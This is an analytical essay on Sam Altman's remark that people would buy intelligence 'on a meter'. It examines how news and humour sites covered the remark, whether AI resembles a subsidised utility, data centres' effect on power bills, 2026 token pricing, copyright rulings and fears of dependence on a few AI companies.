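### Can something be "too cheap to meter" and sold "on a meter"?

Altman's two remarks conflict if taken literally. He used Strauss's phrase "too cheap to meter", which describes a price too low to be worth measuring, and less than two minutes later he described customers buying intelligence on a meter.

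The two remarks are consistent if the first is about price and the second is about billing. Running a 10-watt light bulb for an hour costs about a fifth of a cent at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. The meter records the electricity, but hardly anyone thinks about the cost before switching on the light. Altman said he wanted AI to be something that a future generation "doesn't think about", and AI that cheap would satisfy him even if its use were metered by the token.

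His 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* supports this interpretation, because it forecasts that intelligence will become nearly as cheap as metered electricity. Altman also wrote there that he wanted to make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

AI companies have practical reasons to keep a meter even if AI becomes extremely cheap. Their computers count tokens anyway, and adding them to a bill costs almost nothing, whereas a city has to buy, install and read a water meter for every home. AI use also varies far more from person to person than water use does. A flat fee might cover everyone's short questions, but no company could offer one that also covered jobs costing millions of dollars each.

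Altman's one piece of evidence that prices could fall far enough was a comparison between o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and GPT-5.4, its latest at the time. He said that getting the same answer to a hard problem now cost about a thousandth as much as it had 16 months earlier. That works out to a decline of nearly 180-fold a year, whereas he had claimed a little more than tenfold a year at the Federal Reserve in 2025.

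The new figure deserves some caution because Altman did not name the problem or explain how he had measured the cost. He admitted that he might have the dates slightly wrong and that people in his industry "cite whatever amazing statistic they like". He was also talking about OpenAI's costs, not its prices. Even so, such a fall would make many everyday uses of AI nearly free if customers got most of the benefit.

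OpenAI was also designing its own chip to run finished models. Altman said the chip was meant to be the cheapest to run per watt of power, even if others were faster, and he expected to deploy it at scale by the end of 2026. But he was not certain that better technology would keep pace with demand. He said he was "hoping for a miracle" in efficiency to give the world time to build enough power stations and data centres.

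Gizmodo took intelligence "too cheap to meter" to mean something more like "you get what you pay for", and thought the meter suggested a person who could not pay their intelligence bill. A more suspicious criticism is that the company uses the promise of abundance to sell AI, lets people come to rely on it while it is cheap or free, and then charges them for every use.

Some of what Altman said is compatible with this. He agreed that compute brings in revenue, and investors who have put in $110 billion will want a return. He did not name a price, give a date or commit to passing on savings. If the cost of a task fell from $1 to one cent, OpenAI could halve its price to 50 cents and still keep nearly all of it as profit. Competition, particularly from the cheap Chinese models he mentioned, might prevent that, but he did not make this argument.

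The first interpretation is very probably what Altman meant. It fits his whole answer, and he had been predicting cheap intelligence for almost two years. But it depends on a price forecast that customers cannot hold OpenAI to.

### Energy, public opinion and democratic control

Ogunlesi also asked Altman to explain the difference between chips for training and chips for inference (answering queries). Altman returned to the comparison with human beings that had angered people in February. He said training a model was like the 22 years a person spends learning, from a baby who drops things and sees them fall to a student of college physics. He compared inference to the second an adult needs to solve a physics problem.

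Altman complained again that people compare the wrong things, but he muddled the point. In Rev's transcript, he objects to comparing a human's 22 years of training with an adult's one second, though he presumably meant the model's training, not the human's. He said that if people compared only the answers, the models "already probably are more energy efficient". This version was gentler than the one in New Delhi, because he did not mention food and was explaining a technical term to an audience that had come to hear about infrastructure. He also said plainly that training took a "hugely massive amount of processing power".

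When Ogunlesi asked where the United States was most vulnerable in the global AI race, Altman said one risk was that companies, scientists and the government might adopt AI too slowly. "AI is not very popular in the US right now," he said. He said people blamed data centres for higher electricity prices, and almost every company that laid off workers blamed AI, "whether or not it really is about AI". He called these "headwinds", which suggests that he saw public anger mainly as an obstacle to adoption.

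Towards the end, he took worries about jobs more seriously. He said capitalism had depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, and that this would change if people found it hard to "outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs most AI models. He expected a "painful adjustment" over the next few years and did not think anyone knew what to do about it, though he said he was not "a long-term jobs doomer". People who feared losing their income to AI were unlikely to welcome the idea of also having to buy it by the unit.

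Twelve days after OpenAI announced its Pentagon contract, Ogunlesi asked Altman about his distinction between autocratic and democratic AI. Altman said he generally believed in capitalism and limited government interference, but that AI would change society too much for "the handful of companies that happen to be developing it" to make the decisions. He did not want a government to impose its will either. He said society should agree on the rules through the democratic process, which he hoped could move faster, and AI companies should advise on where the technology was unready or dangerous.

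In the same answer he said that companies like OpenAI were quickly taking on a "critical infrastructure role", and that governments "need to be able to depend on companies like ours". This resembled his defence of the Pentagon deal. People who disliked the deal could reasonably find the remark worrying, because a government that depends on a company for something essential may be reluctant to regulate it strictly.

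Altman's faith in the democratic process is also hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that society almost always chooses badly when it decides how to use scarce compute. He could answer that these are different kinds of decision, since a law can forbid a dangerous use of AI without settling how to divide compute between cancer research and tutoring. But electricity regulation also covers prices and the duty to serve. Altman compared AI to electricity and asked for democratic rules, but he did not say whether those rules should cover what OpenAI charges or whom it has to serve.

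## How news and humour sites covered the remark in March 2026

One of the earliest reports on the interview hardly mentioned the meter. Lichtenberg's article, published in *Fortune* on the morning of 12 March, was mainly about jobs. It opened with Altman's view that AI was upsetting the balance between labour and capital and that nobody knew what to do about it. Lichtenberg then quoted Altman's hopes of making intelligence "too cheap to meter" and flooding the world with it. He later gave the idea of a utility one sentence, which left out the words "on a meter".

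The article was unflattering. Altman had wondered aloud about a "forever deflationary world", in which prices keep falling, and Lichtenberg compared this to a widely shared Citrini Research essay that predicted economic chaos within 18 months. Any alarm the article caused would have been about work rather than bills. Most of the attention soon moved to the single sentence in the clip.

### From the clip to the roundups

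People began posting hostile replies to Chief Nerd's clip on 12 March, the day it appeared. They included the independent film-makers Truthstream Media, the American writer Bryce Greene and the Russian nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin, who called Altman's words "absolutely disgusting". Gizmodo's article, published that afternoon, called Altman "just the man to collect the bills".

The British humour site The Poke followed on 13 March with a list of 15 "clap backs", or sharp replies, taken from X. Its short introduction described Altman as a "gawky tech bro" with an "aggressively capitalist blueprint", and said the remark meant that he wanted to take away people's belongings and sell them back "at a premium". The introduction did not mention that he hoped the price would fall. The article's evidence consisted of the caption from X and the replies to it.

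Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, was also critical but much more thorough. It quoted Altman's whole sentence, including the part about people using intelligence "for whatever they want to use it for". It also quoted his warning that AI would go to the rich if supply ran short, his dislike of central planning and his wish to flood the market. But it made one significant mistake, reporting that Altman had said demand for "metered AI usage" was high. He had said that demand for intelligence would keep climbing, without claiming that anyone was asking for it to be metered.

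Several outlets treated the remark as ordinary business news. Windows Central's *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility*, which credited Business Insider for the story, said metered pricing might suit most people better than a subscription because they would pay only for what they used. The article expressed more doubt about whether it would suit heavy users and asked readers for their opinions.

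Windows Central also suggested that metering might be a "master plan" to solve OpenAI's money problems. It cited a January report that the company could lose $14 billion in 2026 and go bankrupt by mid-2027. But it then put OpenAI's annual revenue at about $13 billion and its spending at up to $1.4 billion, which would make the company very profitable. The spending figure may be a mistake for the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI planned to spend over eight years. Metering wouldn't end the losses by itself. If a job costs OpenAI $1 to run and the customer pays 90 cents, OpenAI still loses 10 cents each time.

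Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026), published on 16 March, quoted the full sentence and explained what tokens are. Robo Rhythms, a blog about AI tools, published a longer commentary in the week after the summit, *Sam Altman Compared AI to Electricity. He Made the Case Against Himself* (2026). It argued that because governments regulate electricity companies so tightly, the comparison should worry investors in OpenAI more than it worries critics.

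The blog Robo Rhythms misquoted Altman. Its quotation has him describing OpenAI's business as selling tokens from models that differed in price and ability. In Rev's transcript, he also predicts that the business "of every other model provider" will look like selling tokens, which the blog left out. The part about price and ability condenses several of his later sentences.

| Outlet | Published | Main angle | What it kept of Altman's wider answer |
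|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg | 12 March, morning | Jobs and the economy | Very cheap intelligence; flooding the world with it |
| Gizmodo | 12 March, afternoon | OpenAI collecting the bills | Very cheap intelligence; higher prices if compute runs short |
| The Poke | 13 March | A paywall around intelligence | Nothing |
| Blaze Media | Within a week | AI only for the rich if supply runs short | The full sentence; the warning about the rich; flooding the market |
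| Windows Central | Within a week | A remedy for OpenAI's losses | Very cheap intelligence; higher prices if compute runs short |
| Tech Newsday | 16 March | A way of charging for AI | The full sentence |
| Robo Rhythms | The following week | A comparison that works against OpenAI | Very cheap intelligence; a range of prices |

An outlet's hostility to the remark was a poor guide to how much context it gave. Blaze Media disliked the remark but quoted more of the surrounding passage than the friendlier sites did. However, it left out "too cheap to meter", so its readers learned what Altman feared but not what he was promising.

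Headlines in The Poke, Blaze Media and Windows Central also said that Altman "wants" this future, although his words were "we see a future". The change has some basis, since he runs a company that intends to sell AI this way. But the wording makes him sound as though he had just decided to charge by use, when OpenAI had been charging developers by the token since 2020.

Three weeks earlier, a short clip of Altman in New Delhi comparing training a model to feeding a growing child had also spread on X. Tom's Hardware reported the criticism of that clip but added that he had gone on to call for more sustainable energy. The Poke included no such context in its coverage of the March remark.

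BlackRock's page about the summit omits the meter remark. Its only quotation from Altman is his line about the cost of infrastructure. People in the room were there to discuss construction and finance, so a sentence about billing may not have seemed remarkable to them.

### Gizmodo's argument about bills and subsidies

Gizmodo made the fullest case against the remark in the first two days. It began with the effect on customers, writing that buying intelligence on a meter "conjures up the nightmarish image of someone being unable to pay their intelligence bill".

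Whether that is a nightmare depends on how badly people will need AI. Someone who loses access to a chatbot today can usually manage without it, or use a free one. But earlier in the same interview, Altman said the heads of large organisations would soon not want to do their jobs without relying heavily on AI. If the same became true of ordinary office work, someone who couldn't pay for AI might be unable to earn a living. Gizmodo didn't quote Altman's earlier comment, though it would have supported the site's argument.

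The article then said that OpenAI and the rest of the industry had been responsible for "skyrocketing energy costs across the country", and that this made an energy slogan a bold choice. It acknowledged that the companies were starting to agree to cover the cost.

Data centres can raise other people's bills, but don't always. Suppose a power company has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the new equipment to serve it adds $100 million a year, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to about 9.2 cents, because the cost of the old wires and power stations is spread over more electricity. If the equipment adds $400 million a year, the fixed cost rises to about 11.7 cents.

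A regulator can also make the data centre pay the whole $400 million, which keeps everyone else's rate at 10 cents. The agreements Gizmodo mentioned are meant to do this. The example leaves out fuel, and a large new buyer can also push up the wholesale price of power in a region where supply is tight. Residents near a particular project may therefore have a strong complaint, but a claim about the whole country needs figures, which Gizmodo didn't give. Altman told the summit that data centres were "getting blamed" for higher prices but did not say how much of the blame they deserved.

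Gizmodo gave a fair summary of Altman's case for building more data centres to avoid a shortage. But building is expensive, and Gizmodo wrote that the funding was "starting to look shaky". It cited OpenAI's recent decision to back out of a planned expansion in Texas because of financing trouble. The expansion was part of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre programme that OpenAI and its partners had announced at the start of 2025.

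Altman told Ogunlesi that OpenAI was already using its first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, to train what he hoped would be the best model in the world, so a cancelled expansion doesn't mean that the existing site was in trouble. The company had also just announced $110 billion of new funding, though this was only about 8% of the $1.4 trillion it had planned to spend. According to Blaze Media, Abilene was the only Stargate data centre in operation, and another, in Port Washington, Wisconsin, was due to open in 2028.

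This was the strongest part of Gizmodo's article. If OpenAI can't finance the buildings, the shortage Altman warned of becomes more likely, and so do the high prices.

Gizmodo then returned to the November 2025 talk of a federal backstop. It said Altman and his finance chief, Sarah Friar, had called on the government "to essentially guarantee their investments". It also said Altman had "echoed" Friar, but he had spoken first. Gizmodo acknowledged that both had since backed away from the idea, but suspected Altman of trying it again less directly. It argued that by calling intelligence a utility, he had tacitly admitted that it would "need to be subsidized by the government, the way other utilities are".

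#### Do utilities depend on subsidies?

Utilities mostly depend on their customers for money. An investor-owned American power company sells shares and bonds to pay for its power stations and wires, then recovers the money through its rates. City-owned utilities and cooperatives also borrow, and their customers repay the debt through their rates. A business can therefore be a utility in every ordinary sense without regular payments from the government.

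Public money does enter the system in many places, though. The federal government lends to rural electric cooperatives on easy terms, as it has since the 1930s, when private companies saw little profit in running lines to farms. Cities can borrow more cheaply by issuing bonds whose interest is free of federal tax. Congress has given tax credits for wind, solar and nuclear power, and it funds a programme that helps poor households with their energy bills. Water systems can get low-interest loans from funds that the federal government helped set up.

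A backstop has a precedent in the Department of Energy's guarantee of about $12 billion of loans for two new reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia. If the borrowers had failed to repay, taxpayers would have covered the loss. Gizmodo could have cited this case, which is much closer to what Friar had seemed to ask for than an ordinary electricity bill is.

Gizmodo was right that governments often subsidize utilities, but wrong to treat subsidies as part of what makes something a utility. Most of these subsidies have a narrower purpose, such as extending service to farms or helping poor families heat their homes. Saying that AI will be like electricity therefore doesn't imply that taxpayers must pay for it.

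Regulated utilities have another protection that OpenAI lacks, because most of their customers cannot leave. If a commission agrees that a new power station was a prudent investment, customers may have to pay for it for decades, even if it turns out to be less useful than expected. They therefore bear much of the risk that shareholders would otherwise carry. OpenAI's customers can switch to Claude or Gemini, or run an open-weight model, so if it builds too much, its investors and lenders stand to lose money. That gives OpenAI an obvious reason to want someone else to share the risk.

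That makes the suspicion reasonable, but it comes from OpenAI's finances, not from the word "utility". Altman used the word to describe how people would buy AI. In the same answer he credited "capitalism, innovation, whatever you want" with showing that flooding the market was best, and he later said that governments "shouldn't interfere too much". He never asked for public money in Rev's transcript.

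Other evidence supported Gizmodo's suspicion better. In October 2025, OpenAI had asked the White House to widen a tax credit to cover AI data centres, and Altman had told Ogunlesi that governments needed to be able to depend on companies like his. A government that depends on a company has a reason to keep it from failing, so that dependence is a more direct route to "too big to fail" than the comparison with water and electricity.

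The setting could support either reading. BlackRock described the summit's purpose as finding ways for "the public and private sectors" to build infrastructure together, which could include government money. But BlackRock's business is investing private money. At another summit, its chief executive, Larry Fink, spoke of a need for "trillions of dollars of investment" in power grids and AI, and BlackRock presented this as an opportunity for the capital it could raise.

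### Which earlier controversies came up

Gizmodo linked the meter remark to existing complaints about data centres' effect on local power costs and about the backstop. It didn't mention the Pentagon contract or Altman's comparison between the energy used by AI and by people, although the comparison had caused trouble in February and he repeated a version of it at the summit. Lichtenberg, Blaze Media, Windows Central and Robo Rhythms didn't mention the comparison either. It seems to have attracted far less notice the second time, perhaps because he didn't mention food.

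Blaze Media's article came closest to mentioning the Pentagon. It linked to another story reporting that Altman had told staff they had no say in military actions, but did not connect that story to the metering remark. Windows Central brought up OpenAI's losses and advertising. Robo Rhythms focused on the company's nonprofit origins, as did one of the posts in The Poke's list.

A boycott of OpenAI over its Pentagon contract was already under way before Altman mentioned a meter, so it can't count as a response to the remark. On 3 March, eight days before the summit, Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reported that OpenAI was renegotiating the contract. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported growing calls for a boycott over the same deal. Some people who saw the clip must have had this in mind, and it probably made them less willing to give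 Altman the benefit of the doubt.

### How large the backlash was

There are no reliable figures for how many people watched or reposted the clip. The clearest numbers come from Reddit, where a thread about the remark in r/singularity, a forum about advanced AI, collected 1,700 comments in 48 hours, according to Robo Rhythms. One comment, which quoted OpenAI's original promise to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", received 2,600 upvotes. Gizmodo's article drew fewer than 40 comments.

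A thread of that size is a lively argument by Reddit's standards. But even if a different person had written each of the 1,700 comments, the commenters would amount to only about two in every million of the 800 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in October 2025. The total also includes an unknown number of comments that defended Altman or were simply replies in a quarrel between two people.

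Where the comments appeared may matter more than their number, because many members of r/singularity look forward to powerful AI and are not the most obvious critics of a plan to sell more of it. If the popular comments were as critical as the ones Robo Rhythms chose to quote, the annoyance had spread beyond people who already disliked the technology. But a busy thread also attracts visitors from the rest of Reddit, and the blog did not say who was voting.

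A list like The Poke's can't show how widely people shared its view, because the replies in it aren't a representative sample. X shows a post to only some users, and the users who see it and feel strongly are the most likely to reply. An editor then picks the funniest or angriest replies to fill an article advertised as 15 brilliant put-downs.

If the clip had drawn 10,000 replies, the editor might have produced exactly the same list whether 1,000 or 9,000 of those replies were hostile, because either number would be far more than the article needed. Fifteen posts can prove that some people were furious and give a good idea of why, but they are compatible with almost any level of public support.

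Pollsters avoid this by choosing whom to ask. A random sample of 1,000 people will usually give a result within about three percentage points of what a survey of the whole population would find. The responses of a million volunteers on a website may not be that accurate, because people who stay silent may think differently from those who speak.

Another reason for caution is that lists of angry replies to Altman attract readers easily. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a backlash against a daily AI podcast about the user's children, which he had called a "cool use case" for ChatGPT. A public figure with this many critics will get hostile replies to nearly anything, and a journalist can find some within minutes. None of the March coverage compared the replies to the meter remark with those to his other statements, so it does not show that the reaction was unusual.

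#### Critics on the left and the right

The criticism crossed political lines. Blaze Media, a conservative company, complained that Altman had compared his product to utilities that people generally regard as human rights, an objection many progressives could have made. It also suspected that when he spoke of flooding the market, he meant that OpenAI should do the flooding. On the left, Greene, who has written for the media watchdog FAIR, posted that a proper society would have thrown Altman into a pit of spikes three years ago. The post gave no argument, and The Poke placed it second in its list. Dugin, who also expressed disgust, belongs to neither side of American politics.

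Gizmodo's worry about subsidies also had support from both parties. During the argument over the backstop, Senator Warren, a Democrat, had accused OpenAI of leaving its losses to the public, and President Trump's adviser David Sacks had ruled out a bailout, though the two agreed on very little else about AI. It is therefore hard to dismiss the reaction as one party's campaign, but a few critics from each side can't show how opinion divided between them.

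#### What the polls can add

Polling suggests that the public was receptive to the criticism. Robo Rhythms cited a March 2026 NBC News poll in which 46% of respondents viewed AI negatively, 26% viewed it positively, and the rest were neutral or unsure. The gap between negative and positive views was 20 points overall and 44 points among voters aged 18 to 34.

The poll was about AI in general, so it doesn't show how many people had heard of the meter remark or whether they minded it. Someone may dislike AI because of layoffs or schoolwork and have no objection to paying by the token. But the figures make it unlikely that the hostile posts came from a small fringe in a country otherwise pleased with the industry.

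Several people at the summit already knew that the public was wary of AI. David McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, said people were "scared of the risk of AI" and of big data centres "showing up in their backyards". In BlackRock's record of his remarks, he added that the industry and politicians had "done a terrible job of talking about what that means". Altman told the same audience that AI was not very popular. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that he had told *Time* more bluntly that "people hate data centers—right now, at least".

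## What social media users objected to, and how well each objection holds

Many replies to the clip were jokes or insults, but a few contained the start of an argument, and bloggers and journalists developed others. Some of these arguments are now easier to judge than they were in March because AI companies changed their prices several times during 2026.

### A paywall around intelligence

In one of the posts The Poke collected, an X user called Bark recalled that OpenAI began as a nonprofit: "Open source. For everyone." Bark then listed what followed, including billions of dollars from investors, closed source code and the conversion to a for-profit company.

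The argument behind the post is that people will increasingly need AI to study and earn a living. If companies sell it by the unit, people who can't pay will fall behind, and a company that promised to benefit everyone shouldn't be building such a system.

Access to ordinary conversation, though, became freer after the remark. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* that free users would soon have unlimited text chats. It still promised this in its *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* in early December, subject to safeguards against abuse. Image creation, file uploads and data analysis had separate limits.

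Free access to ChatGPT comes with ads or tighter limits. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company chooses ads partly by the subject of the conversation, although advertisers don't see the chat. Users who turn the ads off get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation.

Free users also get a weaker model. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), they can use only GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family. The Go plan, which costs $8 a month in the United States, raises the limits on images and files but doesn't include the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* Customers who want Sol have to pay at least $20 a month for Plus. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists three more expensive plans, at $100, $200 and $500 a month.

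#### A month of AI, priced in tokens

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's most capable model, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for developers. GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 and $10. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, cost 10 cents and 50 cents on OpenAI's price list for large organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed the same prices as those for GPT-6.2 Astra.

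A third price matters for agents, which send the model much of the same text at every step. The companies store, or cache, that text and charge far less to process it again. OpenAI charges 40 cents per million cached tokens for Astra, a twentieth of the normal input price, and Anthropic charges 20 cents for Fable.

Suppose someone sends a chatbot 20 messages a day for 30 days. Each message, with the earlier conversation that goes along with it, comes to 1,500 tokens, and each answer comes to 500. The month's total is 900,000 input tokens and 300,000 output tokens, so on Astra the bill is:

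(0.9 × $8) + (0.3 × $40) = $19.20

Now suppose a programmer gives an agent 200 jobs a month. For each job the agent reads 100,000 new tokens, rereads 2 million cached ones and writes 30,000:

200 × [(0.1 × $8) + (2 × $0.40) + (0.03 × $40)] = 200 × $2.80 = $560

| Model | Month of ordinary chat | Month of heavy agent use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.24 | $9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $4.80 | $140 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $19.20 | $560 |
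| Claude Fable 5.2 | $19.20 | $480 |

These bills leave out any charge for storing text in the cache. Without the discount for rereading, the Astra agent would cost $3,600.

A month of chat on a small model costs about as much as a few sheets of printer paper, which helps explain why OpenAI can offer it free and cover the cost with ads. The same chat on the best model costs almost exactly as much as a Plus subscription. Cost starts to become a problem with agents, and real use can be much heavier than in this example. *Fable 5 Goes Paid* (Park, 2026) quoted Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, as having used $110.42 worth of tokens in one day of testing Claude Fable 5. His $100-a-month subscription covered all of it, so Anthropic was charging less for a month than the listed price of that day's tokens.

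#### Falling prices for the same ability

The best reply to the paywall objection is that today's expensive AI soon becomes cheap. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming had fallen about five- to tenfold a year. Estimates vary a lot with the task. Earlier work cited in the paper found that the cost fell about 24-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only about threefold on a harder set.

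Better chips explain part of this. The research group Epoch AI, in *Trends in AI* (2026), put the improvement in AI chips' performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. By itself, that would cut the cost of a task by about a third each year. The rest must come from other sources, such as smaller models that match older large ones, better software and thinner profit margins.

But customers who always want the best model have saved much less. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier. Flagship prices showed no clear trend, because companies charged far more for models that reason before they answer.

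OpenAI's own prices fit this pattern. In 2020, a developer on the Create plan paid the equivalent of $80 per million tokens for GPT-3 after using up the monthly allowance. GPT-6 Luna is a far better model, and its output now costs 50 cents per million tokens, 160 times less. GPT-6.2 Astra's output costs $40 per million, so the price of OpenAI's best model has only halved in six years. Astra may also produce thousands of reasoning tokens before it answers, which GPT-3 did not.

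#### From flat fees to meters

Altman described metering as a future development, and it spread quickly during 2026. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, sells an AI assistant called Copilot. GitHub used to measure Copilot use by counting requests, so a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the customer the same. GitHub (2026) called this "no longer sustainable" and switched every plan to billing by the token from 1 June.

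Subscription prices stayed the same. The $10 plan now includes $10 of credits, which customers spend at each model's published token rates. At the prices above, that would pay for three of the agent jobs on Astra or 14 on Sol. Simple code suggestions are still not metered. But GitHub no longer lets people who have used up their allowance continue with a cheaper model. They now have to wait for the next month or pay more, which is close to what critics of the remark had feared.

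Anthropic did something similar with its best model. Pro plan subscribers could use Claude Fable 5 within their normal weekly limits until 19 July. Anthropic then moved them to "pay-as-you-go usage credits", with some free credit at the start, according to its *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*. They could also upgrade to the $100-a-month Max plan, which lets subscribers use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable.

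Pricing for businesses is moving the same way. OpenAI's price list for large organisations replaces charges per message with charges per token. Frontier's *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for Copilot Business CSP Sales* (2026) reported that from 1 December, Microsoft would turn on usage-based billing by default for new Copilot Business licences bought through its partners. The Point's *The cost of using AI is about to skyrocket* (2026), an Australian opinion piece, compared the earlier years to an all-you-can-eat buffet whose menu was about to change.

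Competition pushed prices down for cheaper subscriptions instead. In June, Google cut its entry-level AI plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, and OpenAI was considering cuts too, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both later released top models with token prices 20% lower than those of their predecessors.

OpenAI didn't always pass on its savings, though. In September it cut the usage included in new $200 Pro subscriptions, and a month later it did the same to existing ones. It said the smaller allowance reflected "our increasingly efficient models". If a task takes fewer resources, a smaller allowance may go just as far, but the customer still pays $200 and OpenAI keeps the savings.

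So far, the paywall objection is wrong about conversation but mostly right about the strongest models and long agent jobs. It matters less if a free chatbot remains good enough for school and most jobs, because expensive agents would then be a luxury or a business cost. But if employers start to expect the output of someone with a team of agents, people with only the free version will be at a real disadvantage.

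### Selling people's own work back to them

In the first post on The Poke's list, the film-makers Truthstream Media imagined AI companies saying, "We stole all your knowledge and art", then putting a meter on it and selling it back. Bark also complained that OpenAI had "scraped the entire internet without asking anyone".

AI companies trained their models on books, articles and forum posts by millions of people. They would have little to sell without that writing, yet they paid most of the writers nothing. Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'* (2026) suggests this is one reason the word "meter" upset people. The same writers may now have to pay for a product that competes with them.

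Defenders of the companies reply that a model learns from books roughly as a student does, and a student who becomes a lawyer owes no royalties to the textbook's author. Anyone can still read the original books and posts. On this view, customers are paying for computing power and for the work of turning a huge amount of text into a model that can answer their questions.

In the United States the legal dispute is mainly about fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the copier took and the effect on the market for the original. Copying is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

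Three federal judges applied this test to AI training in 2025. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in February against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a search tool. Ross appealed. The ruling is a limited guide to ChatGPT because Ross's tool was not a chatbot and served the same market as Westlaw.

Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic* in June. He found that training Claude on books was highly transformative and therefore fair use, and that Anthropic could also buy printed books and scan them. But he did not excuse the company for downloading millions of books from pirate sites and keeping them in a permanent library. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

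Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the authors had not produced good evidence that its models harmed sales of their books. He added that in many other cases training without permission would be illegal. His main concern was that AI could "flood the market" with competing books, songs and articles. Altman used the same phrase at the BlackRock summit to describe what he wanted to do with intelligence.

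Trial judges' rulings don't bind other courts, and no federal appeals court had decided the question by the end of 2025. OpenAI's biggest case was also unresolved then. *The New York Times* had sued it and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of the newspaper's articles.

The word "stole" therefore goes further than most of these rulings. Two of the three judges accepted the training itself, at least on the facts before them, and Anthropic's settlement was for piracy. The settlement paid owners of registered copyrights in books, which left out most of the people Truthstream Media had in mind, such as someone who had spent ten years answering questions on a forum. OpenAI has paid some publishers, including News Corp and the Associated Press, to use their articles, but these deals also leave out ordinary internet users.

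Even if the companies won in court, they might still owe these people something. But paying them individually seems impractical. If OpenAI set aside 5% of $20 billion, its annualized revenue in late 2025, and shared it among 100 million writers, each would receive $10 a year. This is one reason some critics would prefer the public to own part of the companies.

### A second bill for power and water

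Gizmodo's version of this objection was that AI companies had already driven up energy costs across the country before they started talking about meters. Households would in effect pay for AI twice, once to the AI company and again through higher power and water bills. People who never used AI would still pay the higher bills.

Researchers have reached different answers because they studied different places and different parts of the bill. In 2025, a team from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle reported that retail electricity prices from 2019 to 2024 had tended to rise less in American states where demand grew faster, because utilities there could spread their fixed costs over more sales. Much of the increase elsewhere came from replacing old equipment, repairing storm damage and preventing wildfires.

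This is good evidence that data centres did not cause the whole national increase. But the period ended before much of the recent building boom, and a state average can hide differences between regions.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations to be available in a later year. If it expects demand to grow faster than supply, the price rises for all the capacity it buys, including what it needs for homes. PJM's independent market monitor calculated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of one year's capacity. Spread evenly, that would be about $139 per person in the region, although businesses pay a large part of it.

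The effect could grow. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and North Carolina State universities estimated in 2025 that data centres and cryptocurrency mining together could raise the average cost of generating American electricity by 8% by 2030. In parts of Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, the increase could be more than 25%. These figures depend on how many of the planned data centres companies build.

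The evidence on water bills is much weaker. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, less than the country's public water systems supply in half a day. Bills may still rise in a small town if it has to enlarge its waterworks for one data centre and the other customers share the cost.

By the time of the summit, several companies had promised to pay more. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and OpenAI promised to cover its own energy costs at its Stargate sites. Anthropic said in February that it would pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres needed. On 4 March, a week before Altman spoke, OpenAI and six other technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to pay for new power supplies and grid equipment.

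These promises work well for the cost of a new substation or power line, which a utility can trace to one customer. They work less well for a rise in the regional price of power, because every new data centre contributes a little and no single company receives the bill. Anthropic also said it would try to estimate and cover its effect on prices. The White House pledge was voluntary, but a utility commission can make such commitments binding by putting them into the rates that large customers pay.

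Gizmodo was right about some places but overgeneralized to the whole country. The complaint best fits PJM customers, who have been paying more because of demand from an industry that some of them don't use. Metered pricing for AI didn't cause this and could help a little, because customers who pay per token have a reason not to waste tokens or the electricity used to produce them.

### Dependence on a few companies

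Another reply in The Poke's list read, in full, "Very Orwellian words". Tom's Guide developed the worry behind it, arguing that electricity powers machines, whereas AI increasingly takes part in people's decisions, education and creative work. It asked what would happen if a handful of companies controlled advanced reasoning and schools, workplaces and governments came to depend on them.

The comparison with electricity is weakest here. A kilowatt-hour is the same whoever supplies it, and the supplier has no influence over what a customer reads by electric light. An AI company decides how its model answers, what the model refuses to do, and when to replace it with one that may answer differently.

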